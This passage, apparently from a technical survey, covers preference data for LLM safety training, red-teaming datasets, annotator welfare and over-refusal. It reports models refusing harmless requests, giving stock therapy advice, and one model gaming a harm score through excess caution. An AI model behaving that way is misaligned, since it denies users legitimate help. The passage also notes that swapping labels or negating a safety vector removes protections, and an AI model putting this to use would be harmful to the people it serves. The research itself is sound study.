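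*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) made a more controlled comparison by training the same lightly fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and similar amounts of computation. Reinforcement learning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. It used no fixed pairs. Instead, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. This suggests that the benefit comes from comparing good and bad responses to the same request, and that prepared pairs are only one way to do this.

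### When both responses become less likely

DPO widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected responses, but both can become less likely in the process. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. This does no harm if the probability moves to equally good responses, but in the paper's experiments it sometimes moved to responses with the opposite meaning.

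In the first experiment, models were trained on a single prompt with one-word responses. When a 1-billion-parameter model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

This can happen in a simplified model that represents each word with two numbers, one for agreement and one for mildness: (1, 1) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No" and (−2, 0) for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts its internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 1). Each word's score changes according to how well the word lines up with that direction, so "Yes" gains 2, "No" gains nothing and "Never" loses 2. Both training words express disagreement, so most of that shared meaning cancels out, and the remaining difference points toward "Yes". Real models use thousands of numbers per word, and training also adjusts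 the words' own representations in favour of "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

DPO can likewise make a model refuse less often, even when the training data always prefers a refusal to a compliant response. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and generated two responses from each model to every prompt. If only one response was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. If both refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B.

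To find the pairs responsible, the researchers developed a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states as it processes the preferred and rejected responses. A higher score means the model's internal states for the two responses are more alike. On a general preference dataset, groups of pairs with higher scores consistently showed more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

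In the safety data, pairs of two refusals or two compliant responses tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each. Running DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more than that made the refusal rate fall again. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

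Later work has mostly tried to change the loss so that developers can keep more of their data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes the problem to similar pairs, and scales down the rejected response's score so that training pushes its probability down less strongly. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the logarithm in the loss gives the rejected response too much influence. If both responses have a probability of 0.2, lowering the rejected one by 0.1 widens the gap in log-probability by 0.69, while raising the preferred one by 0.1 widens it by only 0.41. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that models learn the two responses in safety pairs unequally, and adjusted the strength of training on each response to compensate.

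*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty behind DPO with other measures of how far the policy has moved. It proves that a measure must meet a certain condition to limit displacement, but not that meeting the condition is enough. A new loss that meets the condition, SquaredPO, reduced displacement in experiments and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. The cause of displacement isn't fully settled. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups blame pairs of similar responses but measure similarity in different ways.

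Displacement complicates the advice to compare C with B. That comparison is the only one of the three that favours the more useful refusal, but both responses are refusals. Razin and colleagues found that training on such pairs with DPO can make a model more willing to comply. The risk may be smaller here because C differs from B more than two stock refusals differ from each other. A developer can reduce it further by adding an SFT term for C, or by using the comparison to train a reward model, which can rank C above B without directly lowering the probability of either.

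## How are harmful and harmless pairs collected?

Collecting harmful-harmless pairs requires harmful responses, which chat models seldom produce in ordinary conversation. In 2022, Anthropic paid people to elicit such responses. Later projects had models write the dangerous prompts, or started from harmful text that people had already posted online. The methods also differ in what annotators record, which matters most when both responses in a pair are harmful.

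### Choosing the more harmful response

Bai and colleagues collected red-teaming conversations in which annotators tried to make the model assist with harmful goals or use toxic language. At each turn, annotators chose the more harmful of two responses. The first round produced 42,000 of these comparisons, compared with 44,000 for helpfulness. For training, the researchers reversed these choices, so the response an annotator had picked became the rejected one.

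For this task, the researchers suggested that regular contributors treat factual errors on important questions as harmful. They also suggested asking nonsensical questions, such as why machine screws matter when cooking pasta, to see whether the model answered as if they made sense. Some rejected responses may therefore be confident mistakes rather than insults or criminal advice.

The response an annotator picked also became part of the conversation, so red-teaming conversations drifted towards harm. Suppose each response has a 30% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. If annotators always continue from the worse of two responses, each turn has a 51% chance of adding a harmful response, and after three turns 88% of conversations contain at least one. If they continue from the better response, the figures are 9% and 25%. Real responses aren't independent, and a model that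 has just given harmful advice may be more likely to give more, which would strengthen the drift.

Bai and colleagues chose this design so that annotators could fully trick and exploit the model, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour.

An alternative, which the researchers tried in early versions of the experiment, is to have annotators provoke harm but choose the less harmful response. Some annotators found it confusing to work towards one outcome and select the opposite, and often made errors. Such errors weaken the training signal. If careful annotators would pick the less harmful response in a certain pair 90% of the time, but enter 20% of their choices the wrong way round, the recorded share falls to 74%. The best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores then falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Clearer instructions might help, and so might having one person write the prompts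 and another judge the responses.

### Red-teaming four kinds of model

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's red-teaming. It covers 38,961 conversations by 324 annotators in the United States, who did not know which model they were talking to. Annotators saw two responses at each turn, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. After each conversation, they rated their success from 0 to 4.

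The researchers tested four kinds of model in three sizes:

| Model | How it worked | Conversations at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model with one sample conversation in its prompt | 1,151 / 2,587 / 1,414 |
| Prompted | The same, with 14 sample conversations showing good behaviour | 2,044 / 2,174 / 17,739 |
| Best of 16 | The prompted model, with a reward model selecting responses | 1,445 / 1,263 / 1,273 |
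| RLHF | The prompted model, trained to raise the reward model's scores | 2,498 / 2,292 / 3,081 |

The largest prompted model has so many conversations because its comparisons trained the reward model. For the best-of-16 version, the prompted model wrote 16 responses, the reward model ranked them, and annotators saw only the two it ranked least harmful. This can greatly reduce how often annotators see harmful responses. For example, if 80% of a model's responses to a prompt are harmful, an annotator who sees two random responses will see at least one harmful response 96% of the time. If a perfect reward model selects the best two of 16, that falls to 14%.

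The best-of-16 models were the hardest to provoke overall, though the researchers thought this was because these models tended to be evasive. The prompted models were about as easy to provoke as the plain ones.

The effect of model size depends on the measure. Annotators' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four kinds of model. The researchers also scored each response with a reward model and took the worst score in each conversation. On this measure, larger RLHF models were harder to provoke, and at 52 billion parameters they matched the best-of-16 model. The other kinds showed no trend. However, the researchers had trained the RLHF models to get high scores from this kind of reward model, so the larger ones may simply have been better at earning those scores.

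The data also reflects the annotators' habits and knowledge. About 50 people produced 80% of the conversations. Some of those paid per task reused one template with a few words changed. Nobody tried to obtain malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. Annotators who asked for dangerous technical instructions may not have known enough to judge the responses.

### Keeping the labels the right way round

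If a developer forgets to reverse the red-teaming choices, the mistake may not show up in the training metrics. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in every pair flips the sign of the best-fitting scores but doesn't change the loss. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is just as high, because their labels contain the same mistake. A policy trained on these scores would learn to produce harmful responses.

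The bug in the story-continuation project, which left a policy writing only explicit text, shows how this can turn out. The bug reversed both the reward and the sign of the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but with both reversed, training still kept the policy close to natural language. Good labels made the failure worse, because the reward model had learned from them which responses were worst. The researchers suggested letting any annotator stop a training run, as workers in Toyota's factories can stop the line by pulling a cord. An easier precaution is to score a few pairs with an obvious right order before training the policy.

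Anyone with the data can also swap the labels on purpose. Ganguli and colleagues recognized that people could use their dataset to train harmful models, but they released it because they judged that it would help safety research more than it would help misuse.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write 77.6% of its prompts, based on human-written examples for each type of harm. This spared annotators most of the work of provoking a model. The dataset contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 responses with safety labels, and 166,800 comparisons. BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same project, took its prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data.

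For each pair, a model wrote one response to a prompt and then ten more. The researchers kept the three least similar to the first, removed any that were garbled, and randomly chose one of the rest to pair with the first. This avoided many near-identical pairs, which add little to training.

Annotators first judged each response together with its prompt, so a refusal of a dangerous request counted as safe. They checked it against 19 categories of harm, including violence, cybercrime, privacy violation, copyright infringement and animal abuse. A response was safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Otherwise, annotators also gave it one of three levels of severity:

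- *Minor* harm requires only simple personal measures. An example is accidentally revealing a friend's contact details.
- *Moderate* harm requires professionals or the authorities, as when someone discloses another person's health records.
- *Severe* harm requires national or international resources. A leak of millions of people's records would qualify.

The categories overlap. Economic crime and white-collar crime, for instance, had a correlation of 0.55.

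Annotators then compared the two responses for helpfulness, for harmlessness, and overall. They saw suggested labels and reasoning generated by GPT-4, because human labels had been inconsistent even after annotators were trained extensively. Consistency improved, but some of the improvement may come from annotators following the same suggestions.

In one published example, a user asks how to bribe an official. One response explains how, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Annotators judged the second response both more helpful and less harmful. In another example, both responses explain how to steal government data, and annotators labelled both as severe harm. They found one more helpful and the other less harmful, a difference that a single overall comparison would not have recorded.

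Ji and colleagues used the harm labels to train a separate reward model, which they call a cost model because higher scores mean more harm. In their notation, the "winner" of a harmlessness comparison is the more harmful response, so a developer who combines this data with other comparisons has to check the direction. They added a term for each response to the usual comparison loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big)$$

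Here $C(x,y)$ is the cost, and $s$ is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. Suppose the model gives two harmful responses costs of 2 and 1. Costs of −1 and −2 would fit the comparison equally well, because the gap is the same. But the added terms total 0.44 for costs of 2 and 1, and 3.44 for costs of −1 and −2, so training favours positive costs for both responses.

This gives the scale a meaningful zero, which ordinary comparisons cannot provide. When people graded responses for safety, the cost model's zero fell between the grades they considered safe and unsafe. A developer can then train a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit.

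The researchers tested the data on three Llama-based models that had already learned to follow instructions. The table shows how often each trained model beat its original version, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness.

| Starting model | BeaverTails, separate labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, overall comparison | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
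| Alpaca2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Separate labels did better than overall comparisons, but the researchers also used a different training method for them, which may explain part of the improvement. Better labels may also not be the only reason the newer dataset did better than BeaverTails. BeaverTails responses came from an early Alpaca model, while the newer dataset includes responses from Alpaca1, Alpaca2 and Alpaca3. For harmlessness, Alpaca1 gained only 2.8 points from the newer data, while Alpaca2 gained 30.2 and Alpaca3 gained 15.4, as one would expect if training on a model's own responses (on-policy data) helps.

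Researchers have continued to use both PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's dataset. For example, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them partly on Anthropic's red-teaming prompts.

### Sorting pairs by safety

For *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators both wrote the prompts and judged the responses. In the safety task, they concentrated on prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and recorded whether the responses were safe. Even with these prompts, only 18% of the comparisons were harmful-harmless pairs, in which the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the comparisons and unsafe in 35%.

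Meta left out every comparison in which an annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer response. This removes careless labels, but it can remove real disagreements, such as a preference for a useful response with a small risk over an unhelpful refusal. The three percentages add up to 100% without the excluded comparisons, so they don't show how common those comparisons were.

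Meta then trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It trained the safety model on its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's red-teaming data, with 10% helpfulness data mixed in. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, where annotators may be choosing on quality alone. The safety model matched the annotators' choice on 94.3% of the safety comparisons they had marked "significantly better", but on only 55.3% of those they had marked "negligibly better" or unsure.

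### Starting from harmful text

A model with strong safety training may refuse to write the rejected half of a pair. Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023), in *SAFER-INSTRUCT*, avoided this problem by working backwards from harmful text that people had already written:

1. The researchers gathered hate speech, sexual content, and posts about self-harm and illegal activities, mainly from social media and existing datasets. Each text served as a rejected response.
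2. A language model wrote a prompt that could have led to the text. The researchers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations in reverse, so that it predicted the prompt from the response.
3. GPT-4 removed prompts that it considered safe to answer. Between 28% and 65% of the examples in each category survived the filtering.
4. GPT-4 wrote the preferred response and checked it. In a second version of the dataset, the preferred response was always the same one-line refusal.

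The result was 10,254 pairs. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 96% were valid in every part.

Shi and colleagues then used DPO to train a small model on 9,000 pairs. Half were safety pairs, and the other half ranked a useful answer to an ordinary prompt above a refusal. GPT-4 rated the original model's responses as safe for 39.6% of the test prompts. This rose to 85.9% after training with GPT-4's preferred responses and to 95.0% after training with the one-line refusal. A similar model trained on Anthropic's comparisons reached 71.8%, and Beaver, trained on BeaverTails, reached 69.9%.

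The researchers made a third of the test prompts with their own method, and most of the advantage over Beaver came from those prompts. On the other two thirds, Beaver averaged 92.0%, and the two new models averaged 92.4% and 94.2%. Those prompts came from Anthropic's data and the BeaverTails test set, so they may have favoured Beaver. Model-built pairs can apparently work about as well as human-labelled ones, but these results don't show that they are better.

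The two responses in these pairs also differ in style, because one is often a social media post and the other is a chatbot's reply. A model could learn to separate them by style instead of safety. Training on the one-line refusal also gives the model no example of a more useful way to decline.

### When both responses are harmful

The four approaches record different things about a pair in which neither response is acceptable:

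| Data | What the record contains | How a pair of harmful responses appears |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-teaming data | Which response is more harmful | The same as any other pair |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harm categories and severity for each response, plus comparisons | Both marked unsafe, with their severity |
| Llama 2 | The preferred response, the strength of preference, and safety | Marked as both unsafe |
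| Safer-Instruct | A preferred and a rejected response | Removed, if GPT-4 notices the harm |

In Anthropic's format, the less harmful of two dangerous responses becomes the preferred one, and training with DPO could then make that response more likely. If the responses also have safety labels, a developer can leave the pair out, add a harmless response, or use the pair only to train a cost model on degrees of harm.

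Leaving out pairs of two safe or two unsafe responses can improve a reward model. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a preliminary experiment with PKU-SafeRLHF in which adding these pairs made a safety reward model perform worse on the researchers' own test set. The researchers attributed this to the small difference in safety within those pairs, and kept only the 51,166 pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. A model trained to rank severity might still benefit from the pairs they removed.

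### The people who read harmful text

Annotators have to read the harmful responses, and in red-teaming they also have to provoke them. Bai and colleagues warned annotators that they might see upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. Ganguli and colleagues consulted people who had worked on content moderation at technology companies. The team let annotators choose topics within their own limits and encouraged them to take breaks and alternate red-teaming with less harmful work.

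Most red-teaming annotators earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The researchers found that people could complete at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. A smaller group earned $20 an hour. Other annotators reviewed conversations they had not written, which the researchers considered potentially riskier. These reviewers could preview and skip conversations, had a shared chat channel for support, and earned at least $20 an hour with no quota.

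The researchers also surveyed the reviewers about how the work made them feel, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid", compared with 1.73 for "attentive". Several reviewers said they enjoyed the work. These results are weak evidence that the work is harmless. The survey was optional, and its 49 responses came from only 15 people, who sent them to the organization paying them. Anyone who found the work distressing may already have left, and the survey did not measure lasting effects.

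Full-time work can involve much more exposure. Ji and colleagues employed 28 annotators for eight hours a day, five days a week. They paid an estimated $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, more than twice Beijing's minimum wage of $3.69. Their statement on fair labour covers pay and hours but includes no data on how the material affected the annotators.

Journalists have reported much worse conditions in outsourced work. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had taken home less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI through a company called Sama. The workers it interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. Their labels helped train a filter for toxic text, not a reward model, but the workers read the same kinds of material.

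## Why do models trained on these pairs refuse harmless requests?

Red-teaming data made Anthropic's early models harder to provoke into harmful responses, but also made many of them less useful. At one stage, Bai and colleagues found that many models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For example, the models recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

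This is a form of over-refusal, which means declining or dodging a request that is in fact harmless.

### Why refusing is easy to learn

The researchers concluded that they had trained the policies too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. A response such as "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a red-teaming prompt, and a model only has to recognize harmful requests to use it. Helpful responses take much more skill, so they take longer to learn. The scores were consistent with this explanation. On red-teaming prompts, the policy scored near the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary part of their range.

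Collecting more of the same data would not have solved the problem. If a bare refusal counts as the least harmful response, a model that has learned to refuse has nothing left to improve. The model also could not learn the "hostage negotiation" that Bai and colleagues wanted, because annotators had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the data contained almost no skilled responses to copy.

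Refusals can spread to harmless prompts when a reward model scores needless refusals as highly as helpful answers. Suppose it gives a refusal 2 on every prompt, and gives a compliant response 2 if the request is harmless and −2 if it is harmful. If the policy estimates a 1% chance that a request is harmful, complying scores 1.96 on average and refusing scores 2. Refusing therefore scores higher whenever the estimated chance of harm is above zero. If needless refusals scored 0 instead, complying would score higher until that chance reached one in three.

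### Testing for over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others mention violence in a video game, ask for a definition, or request private information about a fictional character. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts, most made by changing a few words of a safe one, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. Without these, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score.

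The researchers read every response and classified it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. They counted a response as a full refusal if it only suggested an alternative, such as decorating a piñata when the user had asked about smashing it.

Llama 2's largest chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. It would not explain how to kill someone in *Call of Duty*, even though it identified the question as being about a game. Without the system prompt, which Meta dropped after this and other criticism, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts. A Mistral model refused almost none, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to particular words.

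XSTest is small, and all its prompts are single English questions. Later tests include OR-Bench, which has borderline prompts that look like unsafe instructions, and FalseReject, a large set of prompts that only seem toxic. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) added a multi-turn test, because a model may follow a user's first instructions and then refuse a harmless follow-up.

Researchers sometimes combine over-refusal and safety into one number, which can mislead. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses an F1 score that counts refusals of harmful requests as correct detections and refusals of harmless ones as false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of both, a model that refused everything would still score 0.67 out of 1. Looking at the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately is safer.

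### Over-refusal in 2026

Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 models with public weights. The table shows some of their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
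| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful responses (−0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, while Qwen did well on both. This is good evidence that refusing more doesn't by itself make a model safer, and that a model can refuse few harmless requests without giving many harmful responses. But it doesn't show that a developer can lower one rate in a given model without raising the other, because these models differ in much more than their safety training. The harm figures are less certain than the refusal figures, since the two AI judges disagreed substantially about which responses were harmful.

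Over-refusal also affects some groups more than others. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When a user wrote that they were proud of their Jewish heritage, Llama 3 8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory.

Leading commercial models now refuse very few ordinary harmless requests. *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an over-refusal rate of 0.06%, compared with 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview also responded harmlessly to fewer of the requests that broke Anthropic's rules, 97.84% compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Almost all that difference came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time. A low refusal rate can therefore partly reflect weaker safety training on one topic.

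These tests mostly use clearly harmless requests. Requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose remain difficult, and developers have tried several ways of training models to handle them.

### Using more helpfulness data

Bai and colleagues partly fixed the excessive refusals by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, so that a habit of refusing scored badly on more of the prompts. The final models still showed traces of the habit, and they could not learn from the extra prompts how to respond to harmful requests as a skilled negotiator would.

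Adjusting the mix of prompts is also a crude way to control refusals. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models with different ratios of requests the model should refuse to requests it should answer. They found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal, so a developer who changes only this ratio has to accept more refusals of harmless requests to make the model safer.

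A large amount of helpfulness data doesn't guarantee that a model will answer harmless requests either. In the same project, safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, yet the first policy trained on human safety data got a perfect safety score and refused every harmless request in the researchers' evaluation set.

### Making needless refusals lose

Mu and colleagues traced this failure to the mix of responses in the pairs. They had asked annotators to collect varied responses to each prompt, but had not specified how often the bad responses to a harmless request should include a refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their bad responses. Refusals therefore appeared as good responses three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers.

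To correct this, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt in the safety data with a refusal from a list of about 50. In the new comparisons, the needless refusal ranked below the helpful answer. The policy retrained on the corrected data no longer refused everything.

This remedy takes little work and directly targets the mistake, but it only partly succeeded. The corrected policy still refused about 15% of the harmless requests in a later human evaluation. Fifty stock refusals can't cover every way of dodging a question, such as giving a lecture or recommending a therapist. The Arabic safety study, which also included such pairs, had similarly mixed results.

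### Putting a limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, kept helpfulness and harm apart during training as well as during annotation. Their method uses a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ of the kind described earlier, which gives harmful responses a cost above zero. Ideally, the policy would be as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every response, so the researchers limited the average instead:

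$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The averages are over prompts and the policy's own responses, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. To enforce this limit, the researchers subtract the cost, weighted by $\lambda$, from the reward, so the policy in effect maximizes $R - \lambda C$. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

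Suppose a thorough but harmful response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a careful response has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The careful response scores higher only when $\lambda$ is above two thirds. Once the policy reliably gives careful responses, $\lambda$ can fall again, which reduces the pressure to become more cautious. A fixed weight would maintain that pressure throughout training.

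Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to a 7-billion-parameter model, adding new red-teaming prompts before the second and third rounds. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful. In a separate test, they tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even moderate weights did worse than the adjustable weight, according to GPT-4.

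A limit on the average cost permits some very harmful responses if the others are safe enough. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which meets a limit of zero. Extra caution on harmless prompts can also lower the average enough to permit harm elsewhere. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successor methods that replace the average with stricter conditions, such as a high-confidence guarantee of safety.

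The original experiments didn't report over-refusal separately. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Safe RLHF, and it refused 21.2% of a set of harmless factual questions. They suspect the model had learned to exploit the harm score by being overly cautious.

### Rewards built from rules

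Mu and colleagues also tried to bypass the comparisons. They wrote a policy under which the model should answer some requests, refuse others with a brief apology, and respond to requests about self-harm with an empathetic refusal. They then broke good behaviour into simple statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental toward the user".

A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The rule-based reward is a weighted sum of these estimates, which the researchers add to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model:

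$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is usually the probability of one statement, and $w_i$ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each prompt with a known order of quality. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. They adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the responses correctly. This fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. If a policy refuses a harmless request during training, the rules penalize the refusal immediately, even if no annotator compared such a refusal with an answer.

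The researchers compared three policies. The first column of figures shows how often people judged a response free of unsafe content, and the second shows how often the policy didn't refuse a harmless request. The last column shows the share of safe responses to unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, as judged automatically.

| Training | Safe | Harmless requests not refused | Safe on real unsafe prompts |
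|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 69.34% |
| With human safety data (corrected) | 100.00% | 84.70% | 99.82% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 96.03% |

Rule-based rewards eliminated most of the over-refusal but let through more unsafe responses than human data did. Mu and colleagues summarize the first two columns with an F1 score, which is 97.1 for rule-based rewards and 91.7 for human data. This score treats a needless refusal and an unsafe response as equally bad, so it isn't enough to decide which policy to release. It ranks the policy with no safety data, at 95.8, above the one trained on human safety data, and few developers would agree with that ranking after seeing the last column.

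The method needs far less human labelling (tuning the rules took 518 labelled responses), and changing a rule is quicker than collecting new comparisons. It also avoids some annotator habits. In one experiment, annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other regions. But the rules only work for behaviour that people can describe in simple statements. Detecting a refusal with rules is much easier than assessing whether an explanation would change someone's mind.

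### Judging the response as well as the request

The rules still sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when slightly different wording made it sound suspicious.

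Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, instead rewards the most helpful response that stays within the safety policy. One model scores the response for safety, $s$, and another for helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A clearly unsafe response gets zero reward, however useful it is. A safe response can score highly by answering the question, or by explaining a refusal and offering a good alternative. In the earlier example about entering a neighbour's house, a bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. Adding advice about locksmiths might raise both helpfulness and the reward to 0.6. This encourages the model to act as the negotiator that Bai and colleagues wanted. If the scores were added instead of multiplied, a useless refusal and a fully helpful but dangerous response could get the same reward.

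Before this stage, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. If a user says they intend to cause harm, the policy requires a refusal even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

The researchers tested the method on two otherwise similar models, one trained with refusals and the other with safe completions. In an evaluation of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human raters judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The raters found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30%. Automatic grading showed small gains in helpfulness on harmless prompts and a much larger gain on malicious ones, where the refusal-trained model usually gave a bare refusal.

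The last result is about better refusals, so it is weak evidence about over-refusal. Safety also got slightly worse on openly malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although the researchers think the additional failures were less serious. The method depends on the safety scorer detecting dangerous detail, which can be difficult in technical subjects. And if a harmless question gets only safety advice and a list of alternatives, the user still doesn't have an answer, and XSTest would count the response as a refusal.

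### Adjusting the balance after training

All of these methods fix the balance during training, but a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers need different ones. Liang and colleagues made the balance adjustable by training four versions of a model with DPO. One learned to be helpful, one to be harmless, and the other two learned the opposite from the same pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. Subtracting the parameters of the unhelpful model from those of the helpful one gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and the harmless and harmful models give another. A developer adds both to the starting model:

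$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_1(\theta_{\text{helpful}} - \theta_{\text{unhelpful}}) + \eta_2(\theta_{\text{harmless}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}})$$

Changing $\eta_1$ or $\eta_2$ takes seconds and requires no further training. With both set to 1, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 10.1% of the harmless factual questions, about half the rate for Safe RLHF. Two simpler DPO methods refused even fewer, 6.5% and 6.7%, but GPT-4o rated their responses as considerably more harmful.

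The training method mattered more than adding vectors. When the researchers built the vectors with PPO instead of DPO, the Llama model refused 69.8% of the harmless questions. Yet its average scores from the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models both rose, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the model had improved. The result closely resembles Anthropic's experience in 2022.

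Adjustable safety can also be misused. A negative $\eta_2$ makes the model more harmful, so anyone with access to the vectors could remove the protection as easily as a developer could relax it. The researchers also had no principled way to choose the best settings, so they found them by trial.

Other methods leave the parameters alone and change how the model generates its responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* handles the trade-off between reward and cost during generation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activity to add explanations and alternatives to bare refusals, while trying not to change which requests the model refuses. This could make an unnecessary refusal less frustrating, but it isn't designed to make the model answer.

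### When over-refusal may be worth the cost

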